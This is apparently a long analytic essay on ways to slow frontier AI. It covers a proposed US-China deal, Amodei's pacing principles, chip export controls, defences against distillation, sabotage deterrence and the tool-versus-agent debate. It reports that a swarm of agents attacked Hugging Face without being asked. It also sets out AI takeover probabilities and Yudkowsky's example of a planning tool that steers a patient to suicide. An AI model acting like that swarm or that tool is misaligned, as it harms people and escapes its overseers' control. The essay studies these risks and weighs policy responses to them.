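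Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains that under the deal the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would still train the models and sell their services. Both governments would raise the limit on the models' capabilities at the same time and by the same amount.

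The rule that AI research must be public covers how developers train their models and what they do in their research clusters, but not customers' conversations. It gives away almost all of the American lead. Kokotajlo wants this because he thinks an AI monopoly, or a handful of companies each controlling a huge number of AI systems, would be terrible for the world even if the systems were safe.

He also wants the parties to be able to undo the deal. If it collapsed after some years, the world would have perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute as when the deal began, and the new race would be faster than the old one. Under Plan A, the parties would therefore destroy the data centres built since the agreement if it broke down. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". It would return the stock of chips to roughly its old level, but it would not restore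 the American lead, because China would keep the research that US companies had published.

According to Astral Codex Ten, an enforced tie would suit Chinese leaders because they would share some of the American worries about the speed of change and would also be losing the race. The US would have to be attracted by safety and by the promise that the benefits of AI would still arrive quickly. Thomas Larsen, another of the scenario's writers, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Even at that pace, the scenario has the economy roughly doubling every year and only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

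According to Rodriguez and Cox, the group puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5 to 20 percent.

### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The scenario puts the agreement before the pause, but the group's more recent advice reverses the order. In July, Kokotajlo already thought that the US should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. On 1 December 2026, Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, went further and called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US was serious. Lifland said the US should then try very hard to negotiate either Plan A or Plan S, a longer shutdown like the one in MIRI's draft treaty.

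Lifland would have the US resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese Communist Party seems determined to race whatever happens. The US should then go as slowly as it can without losing, while working to slow China down. The group calls this Plan B.

Lifland was responding to Amodei, who had rejected a pause partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. They disagree largely about how much time safety needs. Lifland reads Amodei as thinking that the right choices at home could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead over China allows, so the US will probably need China's agreement. If a year were enough, Amodei's position would be much stronger, because the US lead might cover most of that year.

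Lifland's sequence gives China an immediate benefit and relies on the US being able to resume racing if China doesn't respond. The US has to make its threat to resume believable while also making the pause look sincere. It would help if the US said in advance how long it would wait and what it wanted to see from China.

### Objections to Plan A and the replies

The most serious objection is about how the deal would split the gains. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions that make Plan A attractive to China are the ones most likely to make it unacceptable in Washington. China would get access to American algorithms, time to catch up, and a place near the frontier. If the deal instead kept the US decisively ahead, Beijing would see it as containment. Friedman adds that verification cannot save a deal whose terms one side finds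 unacceptable. The research group Forethought has also criticised the plan for empowering China, and one reader of that critique suggested looking for a deal that would preserve the current balance of power.

Astral Codex Ten partly answers this by arguing that AI would create a surplus large enough to satisfy everyone. But the same essay acknowledges that governments also care about relative power. If the US economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the US economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years, and the US could easily crush China. Plan A therefore limits growth on both sides. That protects China from falling behind later, but it doesn't compensate the US for the lead it gives up at the start, so Friedman's objection still stands.

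Another criticism is that Plan A treats China as a single actor. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a commenter accepted that the deal would be good for China but doubted that it would be good for Xi Jinping and his inner circle, who would lose power relative to newly rich citizens. One reply was that these leaders would fare worse without the deal, because they are on course to lose the race for lack of compute, and losing could mean being overthrown or killed. This is persuasive only if Chinese leaders think superintelligence is near. Friedman notes that, by the AI Futures Project's own account, the Chinese Communist Party does not yet appreciate what is at stake. He also thinks that Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that foreigners inspect.

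Some readers doubted that either side would keep the deal. One argued that each country could always gain an advantage by secretly building a slightly more powerful AI than the agreement allows. Fear of AI would lead the two countries to set a lower limit, but they would still have a reason to exceed it. Another replied that countries sometimes honour their commitments even when they would gain by cheating. That is true, but Plan A's designers put so much work into verification because they don't want to depend on it. Friedman reports that they still see a roughly 48 percent chance of the agreement collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years.

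The US government would also be trading a lead it doesn't own. Friedman points out that the laboratories and data centres are private, that Congress controls legislation and spending, and that a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that the government would take over the AI companies if it believed in superintelligence, and would otherwise have no reason to make a deal with China. Plan A would also involve other countries, by placing Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the other side could destroy them. Friedman objects that this treats the host countries as merely convenient locations, and he fears that such exposed sites would tempt someone to strike early in a crisis.

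A commenter pointed out that nobody can reverse a requirement that companies publish their research if it turns out to be a mistake. Others feared that publication would spread an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The group replied that companies will invest less in new algorithms if competitors get them for free, and that it prefers progress to come from chips, which governments can count and destroy. But another commenter said that Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's writers, has since conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithms will have to come from regulation.

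Some critics wanted a tougher deal. One asked why governments with the will to do all this wouldn't destroy the chip factories and their equipment. Rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again might take 10 to 20 years, so the collapse of the agreement would be much less dangerous. A member of the team thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about hidden projects. A secret stock of 100,000 chips, insignificant while compute is plentiful, might be decisive once almost none is left. The critic thought espionage would probably expose such a project.

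Several people complained that tracking every chip would create a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the rules to those for controlled medicines such as Xanax, whose manufacturers and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections. The comparison works well for registration and inspection. It is weaker for the proposed rule that would let either the US or China remotely halt the chips in any of the data centres, since no foreign government has that power over American pharmacies.

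A column in Semafor's *View* described the plan as a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed for the sake of humanity. Kokotajlo told the columnist that the aim was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped more savvy people would turn it into something compelling. The day after the release, Larsen (2026) acknowledged "tons of uncertainty" in his post *Plan A* and asked others to write equally detailed rival scenarios.

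Friedman suggests starting much smaller, with crisis hotlines, limited inspections of declared civilian data centres, shared tests for particular dangerous capabilities, and conditional relief from export controls. Each side could withdraw these concessions if the other cheated. Such steps seem more likely to survive a change of president. But they would take years to add up to a halt, and on the AI Futures Project's timeline there may not be enough time.

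### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical case is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted 49 months, from the first atomic test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. The US offered to give up the monopoly during that time.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to represent the US at the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the offer in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. The US would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the controls were working. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

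Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons, the US would destroy its bombs within three months, and controls would come later. Under Baruch's terms, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the US still had a working arsenal. It would also have lost the protection of its veto, in a body where the US and its allies had a majority. Stalin may well have refused any version of the plan, since in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In December 1946, the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet support the plan was never put into effect.

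The British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the US should press harder while it was the only country with atomic bombs. In articles and speeches between 1945 and 1948, he argued that the West should demand international control of atomic energy and threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused. He expected Moscow to give in, but accepted that the West might have to carry out the threat. He later denied having held this view, then confirmed it in a 1959 BBC interview. His proposal would have turned the trade into something close to a pivotal act. It might not have worked, since the US had only about nine bombs in mid-1946.

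The US neither coerced the Soviet Union nor improved its offer enough to win Soviet agreement, and it misjudged how much time it had. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb in 1953. With the help of spies in the American project, Soviet scientists built a close copy of the American plutonium bomb and tested it in 1949.

In the worked example, the US had the most to offer because it had already won the race, but that also gave it the least reason to bargain. Baruch's terms let the US keep its advantage until the last stage, and the Soviet Union preferred to catch up. Lifland's advice to pause first would avoid this particular difficulty, because the US would stop before asking China for anything.

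AI differs from nuclear weapons in some ways that make a deal easier. Kokotajlo points out that nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on the country that owns them, but he thinks AI systems built under current conditions are more likely than not to do so. A president also could not use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator of the United States, but might be able to use superintelligence that way. An American government that believed this would have selfish reasons to stop that Truman did not have. The US lead in AI is also much shorter than its nuclear lead was, so by the logic of the example the US should be more willing to give it up.

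But a country with a shorter lead can also get less in exchange for giving it up. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no bomb, while China already has capable models and might hope to catch up within a year. Truman could also have stopped making bombs without asking anyone to give up a profitable product, whereas an AI pause would require companies to do so.

Kokotajlo prefers to compare Plan A to the alliance between the US and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two countries had been close to enemies, and Soviet spies were stealing atomic bomb secrets throughout, yet their staffs coordinated constantly. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials working together in the same way. But the wartime alliance had an enemy that both governments could see, and it broke down soon after that enemy was defeated.

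## Slowing down within the lead while restricting rivals

A leader whose rivals will not sign an agreement can still slow down by itself, as long as the delay is no longer than its lead. It can also extend the lead by denying its rivals what they use to keep up: advanced chips, the outputs of its models, and copies of the models themselves. Neither step requires the rivals' consent or an AI strong enough to overpower them.

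Suppose a dangerous level of capability is 12 months of work away for the leader and 18 months away for its rival. If the rival works at full speed, the leader can spread its 12 months of work over 18 and still arrive no later than the rival. If restrictions slow the rival by a quarter, the rival needs 24 months, and the leader can work at half speed. This delays the danger by a year, six months from the lead and six from the restrictions. In general, a lead of L months lasts L/(s − r) months, where r is the leader's speed and s is the rival's, both as fractions of the rival's unrestricted speed.

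### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

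He saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are far more informative, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk. His plan therefore depends on alignment being solvable in roughly that time. He rejects a full stop because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, because AI's benefits are so great, and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

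The plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that others can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic has committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
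3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while the US holds on to its export controls. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the deal Amodei has in mind would ban uses such as designing biological weapons, require safety tests before release, and set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI.

The lead limits the second step. Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI quotes Amodei as writing that Chinese projects "will pull ahead" if democracies slow down by more than their lead. Amodei therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible". Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) quotes his prediction that restrictions on China would widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years.

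Amodei wants an extra year or two, but by his own estimate US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. The restrictions would have to provide the remaining time, but they would take years to have their full effect, and the swarm he feared might be only months away. If it came that soon, the US would have only its present lead to use.

In November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in some detail:

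1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before releasing it, and they report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company accepts embedded evaluators, much as banks accept supervisors.
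4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to develop the next ones. Safety work is exempt, and a qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. Regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match.

The waiting period is the most concrete of these. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep the loop of AI building AI from running out of control and give people time to study each model. A 90-day wait would let a company go round the loop about four times a year, and a 60-day wait about six times, but neither would limit how much a model improved each time. One of four options in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a much longer wait, under which companies could automate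 AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. In the long term, the project would prefer to cap the risk that each company may create, as judged by outside assessors.

The fifth principle would cause most of the slowdown, but Amodei gives no values for the thresholds and would let an agency set them. So nobody can yet tell whether his law would use up a month of the US lead or all of it.

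Some objections have nothing to do with China. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who would control the kill switch. He also expects the big companies to write the rules and use them to keep others out. Exempting smaller companies from the rules helps only until one of them reaches the frontier. By contrast, Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down doesn't go far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

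### Plan B in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project also has a plan for holding China back, but as a fallback. *AI 2040* contrasts its recommended deal with four alternatives, including Plan B, which Timewell sums up in an explainer on the scenario as sabotaging China. Such a campaign would target Chinese data centres and chip factories and could escalate to military strikes. The Plan B on Greenblatt's ladder is milder and centres on safety work.

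Amodei wants to restrict China now and negotiate at the same time. The AI Futures Project treats an all-out effort to slow China as a fallback if negotiation fails, partly because sabotage would destroy the trust that a deal needs. The two also disagree about how much a lead can improve safety. In the project's example, the most dangerous stretch of progress would take 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 percent chance of AI takeover. Regulating US companies while staying ahead of China would reduce that chance to around 40 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but a plan that leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster even when it works as intended is second best.

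The group nevertheless favours slowing down even without a deal, since the US could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.

### Chips, model outputs and stolen weights

Export controls on chips are the main restriction on rivals. Frontier AI needs large numbers of advanced chips, which China cannot yet make in quantity. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said that access to these chips and the tools for making them is the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. The total computing capacity of Huawei, China's main chip designer, will equal only 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, according to an analysis that Anthropic cites and The Decoder reports.

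The Institute for Progress has projected how much compute each country would add in 2026. Astral Codex Ten gives the results:

| Policy | Compute the US adds for each unit China adds | Rough lead if total compute came to match |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls, no smuggling | 31 | 16 months |
| Export controls, smuggling at the usual rate | 10 | 11 months |
| Direct sales of a more advanced chip | About 2 | 3 months |

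The last column is a rough extrapolation from the institute's estimate that 16 times as much compute is worth about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. The figures leave out whatever China gains by copying. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the safety rules now under discussion would add up to 2 percent to the cost of training. By the same arithmetic, a 2 percent increase would shorten the US lead by about three days.

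Export controls don't fully keep American chips from Chinese companies. Smugglers bring chips into China through Singapore and Malaysia, and the US agency responsible for stopping them has about $50 million a year to spend on chip controls. Chinese companies can also rent American chips remotely in Southeast Asian data centres, which NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes as a harder loophole to close. Amodei wants limits on remote access, and Mowshowitz lists three export-control bills he supports.

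The US government has been less keen. Donald Trump has kept the controls on the most advanced chips but has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200. China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American weapons makers need. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution notes that American data centres also depend on many Chinese components. Sharply tightening the controls might therefore slow American companies too.

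Measures against distillation aim to stop rivals from training their own models on a leading model's answers. A rival can open thousands of fake accounts and ask the model millions of questions. ChinaTalk mentions a campaign by Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 percent to under 1 percent.

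But companies can't hide everything their models do from paying customers. When a model writes software, the customer sees the files it edits and the tests it runs, and a rival can train on those actions without seeing the reasoning behind them. Resellers in China also provide access through foreign addresses, and some sell their users' conversations as training data. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. Closing these gaps would probably require restricting who can use the models at all, which would cost the companies far more revenue.

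Theft is potentially much worse, because one successful theft could wipe out the lead. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model without training it. The AI Futures Project thinks US companies are far from able to keep out a determined state, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might have it almost immediately afterwards. If they slowed down and used the time to improve their security, they might end up with a larger lead at the level of capability where it matters most. I find no comparable argument for the other restrictions, which only protect a lead that slowing down uses up.

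### What a US slowdown would do to Chinese progress

The remaining restriction is to release new models later. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis compares how this and limits on what US companies may use to develop AI would each affect China. The comparison depends on how much Chinese companies gain from following American ones.

ChinaTalk calls this gain "drafting", after the cyclists who ride behind a leader to save energy. It estimates that without drafting, China would be 13 to 14 months behind the US instead of about seven. When the US slows down, China gains less from drafting, so China's progress should slow too.

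The first kind of slowdown would limit the companies' compute or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to use up much of the US lead but not all of it, since each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. At about three months per doubling, halving the compute that US companies spend on developing models would shorten the 13-month lead by about three months. The actual lead would then fall to between three and four months if drafting always saved China six and a half months, or to about five months if drafting always closed half of the gap.

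A harsher limit that cut US companies to a tenth of their present research compute would set them back about 11 months, leaving them barely ahead even if China got no help. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals is close to this. Once AI could fully automate software engineering, companies would have to spend 70 percent of their compute on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish. Because some of the safety research would also help improve capabilities, about a tenth of their compute would in effect go towards new capabilities. This would cut research compute by less than tenfold, because companies already use some of their compute to serve customers, but it could still use up most of the lead.

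If US companies keep each new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese companies have to wait six months longer to distil it. ChinaTalk expects the gap between the best US and Chinese systems to hold, and perhaps to widen. The gap could not exceed 13 or 14 months, which is how far behind China would be without any help. US companies would lose some revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

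Holding back releases does not slow AI development, as ChinaTalk acknowledges, because capability keeps growing inside the companies. It only lengthens the lead, so a government that wanted more time for safety would have to combine it with other limits. It would also give the public less warning of what was coming. The nine-month rule among the AI Futures Project's options would probably have the opposite effect, because companies would release new models to the public before using them for their own research.

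ChinaTalk's conclusion that the US could regulate alone without losing its lead seems plausible for moderate measures, but the estimates behind it are uncertain. The 13-month figure assumes that compute will keep producing capability as it has in the past. The estimate for distillation relies on little evidence, such as experiments with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The analysis also assumes that companies short of compute will not find better algorithms faster than companies with plenty of it, which is reasonable because companies with more compute can run more experiments.

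Even when the average US lead is large, the lead in the most important skills can be much smaller. ChinaTalk thinks China is closest to the US in software engineering, the skill AI systems need most to automate AI research. China also seems to have relied most on following US companies in this area. If a Chinese company automated its research while American rules held US companies back, it might no longer need anyone to follow. Delaying a release also does not stop spies, who would have six more months to steal the model while it was still ahead of everything on the market.

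### Whether any lead would feel large enough

Qian doubts that the US would ever use its lead to slow down. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that stricter controls would put the US further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. She asked how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation.

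In her view, the obstacle is more psychological than technical. Measurements keep showing that Chinese models are months behind, yet people keep finding other reasons to think China is winning. They point to its engineers, though 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 were still at US institutions in 2025. They also cite its electricity, but power cannot replace the chips China lacks.

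AI companies have encouraged these worries. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the fear of China to argue against regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, has put the US lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Someone who reasons this way will not use a longer lead to slow down either.

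Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) supports the broader worries. It argues that American debates make the US look stronger than it is by focusing on chips, frontier models and cloud computing and neglecting raw materials, networks and devices, where China is strong. That may well be right about who will profit from AI, but it has less bearing on Qian's question, which is whether the US can train its next model more slowly without losing its lead.

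In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the US already has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This is a good answer to Sacks, but it is hard to reconcile with wanting as large a lead as possible. A government could guard against Qian's problem by deciding in advance how many months of its lead it would give up and what evidence would make it speed up again. It could also start slowing down immediately instead of waiting for the restrictions to work.

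### How China might respond

Restrictions might also make China less willing to slow down. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Sputnik quotes from the state-owned *Global Times*, called it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to widen the lead over it. Both outlets have reasons to criticise an American company, but the two aims are in tension. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer says that China takes the risks of AI seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. China has begun to describe bans on distillation as an unfair trading practice.

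The US could instead bargain with the restrictions. LawAI suggests trading them for Chinese agreement to pacing. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) likewise describes a longer lead as a source of negotiating leverage as well as extra time. Because chips are hard to take back, the US would probably want to relax the restrictions in stages.

China could also respond with sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in 2025 that a state would attack a rival's AI project before it produced a system that could dominate that state. The attacker might secretly corrupt a training run or, in an extreme case, bomb a data centre. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction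 of the Cold War.

Under this kind of deterrence, each state knows that the other can cripple its AI projects, so neither expects to gain from a bid for dominance and neither makes one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already in this position, because sabotage is relatively easy. Supporters conclude that governments should prepare by building up their means of sabotage and making clear which actions would provoke which response.

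If they are right, a leader that restricts its rivals and openly tries to widen its lead risks provoking an attack. Slowing down might make the leader look less threatening, but only if its rivals could see that it had slowed down and believed that it would not race ahead later. The US would be an easy target in some ways. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that its data centres rely on Chinese-made components, many of which China could compromise for surveillance or sabotage, and that moving this production to the US would take years.

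There are good reasons to doubt that MAIM would deter reliably. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires a state to notice a dangerous project before it succeeds. The decisive progress may happen inside a data centre without any change visible from outside, and US companies already keep their best models private for months. A state might act too late if it waited for proof, or attack a harmless project if it didn't.

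It is also unclear whether the threat is believable. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war, and a government might not take that risk over a training run whose results nobody can predict. Covert sabotage is less dangerous for the saboteur, but it may cause only a delay, because the victim can restore a copy of the model, move the work elsewhere and improve its security. Supporters can reply that repeated delays are enough, which may be true as long as the victim's defences don't improve faster than the attacks.

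Finally, the standoff could be unstable in a crisis. Friedman makes this point about the deliberately exposed data centres in Plan A, and it applies to MAIM too. Nuclear deterrence has been stable partly because submarines and other forces can survive a first strike and retaliate. Data centres cannot be hidden, so a government that expects to lose them, perhaps because of a false alarm, has a reason to use them quickly or strike first. MIRI also rates the risk of war as high in its Threat of Sabotage scenario.

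Plan B has the same weakness. If the US government sabotaged Chinese data centres to protect its lead, China would have a reason and a precedent for sabotaging American ones, and the US has more data centres to lose.

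## Deploying only narrow or tool systems and withholding general agents

As well as limiting what rivals can build through export controls or sabotage, a leader can limit what it builds itself. It would keep developing AI that works in one field or only answers questions, but would not build or release general agents. Supporters expect that this approach, unlike a complete halt, would provide most of what people want from AI, such as better medicines and faster science, and some defence against agents that others build.

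Refusing to release agents is a much weaker safeguard than refusing to build them. A company that sells only question-answering systems but lets agents do its own research still risks recursive self-improvement, and outsiders would see little of it.

### Where a tool ends and an agent begins

Suppose a company wants AI to help find a cure for a disease. The simplest system estimates whether a given molecule would make a useful drug, and people decide what to do with the estimate. A more ambitious one designs new molecules and suggests experiments, but chemists still choose which to run. A third controls a robotic laboratory, where it runs an experiment, reads the result and picks the next one. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes early systems of this kind. A fourth gets a budget and an instruction to bring a cure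 to market, and it might hire contractors, lobby regulators and rent more computers to do so.

| System | Breadth of competence | Autonomy | Pursuit of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores molecules | One task | None | None |
| Designs molecules and suggests experiments | Chemistry | None | Only within a request |
| Runs a robotic laboratory | Chemistry | High inside the laboratory | Over many experiments |
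| Brings a cure to market | Almost any task | High | Over months or years |

The third system is a narrow agent rather than a tool, because the AI receives the results and acts on them without asking anyone. It can do only what its laboratory allows, though in biology that could still be a great deal. The fourth is a general agent, which worries people most because almost anything might help it reach its goal.

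*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three "pillars": intelligence, the ability to acquire and use knowledge; affordances, the actions open to a system; and goal-directedness, a preference for one outcome over another. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. A classifier that only learns how often things occur has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers count errors on one class twice as heavily as errors on another.

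One view is that an AI needs three pillars (intelligence, affordances and goals) to be dangerous in the way people fear, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. A leader can therefore withhold general agents in two different ways. It can deploy narrow systems, whose intelligence is restricted to one field, or tools, which can cover every field but have restricted affordances and goals. All three pillars are matters of degree, so it is hard to say exactly where either restriction should begin.

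### Karnofsky's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

The argument over tools goes back to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for neglecting the distinction between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example of a tool, Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one but leaves the driver free to ignore it.

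Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that first calculate which action would best achieve some result. A tool then explains that action to the user, whereas an agent carries it out. Programmers can separate these two steps in most software, so he thought people should expect AGI to work as a tool by default. He believed a tool AGI would be extraordinarily useful and much safer than an agent, and might help researchers solve alignment.

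In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky argued that both steps are harder than they appear. The first step can't check every possible action, because there are too many. He used the Rubik's Cube to show how hard good planning is. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A tool that plans better than people would have to do original research of this kind and write its own code. Its answers would depend on how it searched as well as on what the user had asked for.

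If a tool recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will supposedly cure cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein folds as predicted. The designers might then require the tool to choose plans that users understand. But a program that selects explanations by their effect on the user's beliefs already acts to influence someone. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that death is certain and near, which leads the patient to commit suicide and so eliminates the disease at no cost.

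This objection hurts Karnofsky's proposal most, because the proposal relies on human approval to make the tool safe. It applies mainly to systems that produce plans. A program that only estimates whether a molecule is toxic has far fewer ways to mislead anyone, and chemists can test the molecule. *Tools want to become agents* describes another problem with plans. If a user asks for the best plan that uses all available resources, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. If the user follows that plan, the AI becomes an agent.

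### Gwern on why agents win

Even if tools are safe, people may switch to agents. The essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents have an economic advantage and a learning advantage over tools.

An agent's economic advantage is that it doesn't have to wait for a person. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, better AI can never make the program more than twice as fast as it is now. If human review takes a share h of the total time, an agent that skips it works 1/(1 − h) times as fast, which is twice as fast when h is 50 percent and ten times as fast when h is 90 percent. Where the AI's own work takes up the rest of the time, faster AI increases h, so the pressure to remove the person grows. In drug development, however, patients take months to respond to a treatment, so an hour of review adds almost no delay.

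Human overseers can also come to make results worse. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from its suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Agents' learning advantage comes from choosing what to learn from. To find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range, an AI needs on the order of a thousand results if it studies random doses, but only ten if it chooses each dose to halve the remaining range. Gwern's larger example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which reached professional strength by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself.

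Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can decline to act and just answer questions, so the best agent can match any tool. A leader who forgoes agents should therefore expect to have less capable systems. The proof does not cover safety, and Gwern concedes that agents can be harder to build and need more computing power to train.

### Drexler's services

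In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubted that the choice between a tool and an agent was the right way to picture advanced AI. Earlier writers had mostly imagined superintelligence as a single mind that pursues goals. Drexler instead started from how companies produce AI and what they use it for. Their research and development produces services that each perform some task.

Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, explains that each service has a specific, bounded task, such as translating a text or diagnosing a patient. Some services do AI research and help people build better services, including better research services, so each improvement helps produce the next. Together, the services could surpass human ability at almost everything before anyone built a single general agent. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services", using "comprehensive"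 for the breadth of ability that "general" describes in AGI.

Drexler doesn't deny that people will want agents. The encyclopedia entry *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes him calling them "a class of service-providing products", and he considers them optional because progress doesn't depend on them. If he is right, a leader can refuse to build agents and still have superintelligent help with medicine or engineering. This would undercut Gwern's learning argument, since the research process as a whole could run experiments and choose data without any single system having its own goals.

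Drexler's model is a poor basis for a halt. It includes an intelligence explosion, in which automated research speeds up all of AI, and withholding agents wouldn't slow that down. Withholding them would also leave excellent components widely available that somebody else could assemble into an agent.

### How companies build and sell AI now

Language models partly support each side of the old dispute. Developers first train a model to predict an enormous fixed body of text, which gives it no goals by Bengio and colleagues' definition. This produced far more general ability than one might have expected without agency, as Karnofsky had hoped. It also made it easy to build a single model that can translate, write software and discuss a diagnosis, whereas Drexler had pictured many specialised services. He has since written that his general model fits events quite well, although language models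 diverged from anything he had anticipated.

Developers then reward the model for giving answers that people like and for completing tasks. They also let it use other software, so it can now edit files, run tests and work for hours without a person approving each step. According to Bengio and colleagues, the leading companies are increasingly focused on generalist agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says this is because customers want such agents and they make business sense.

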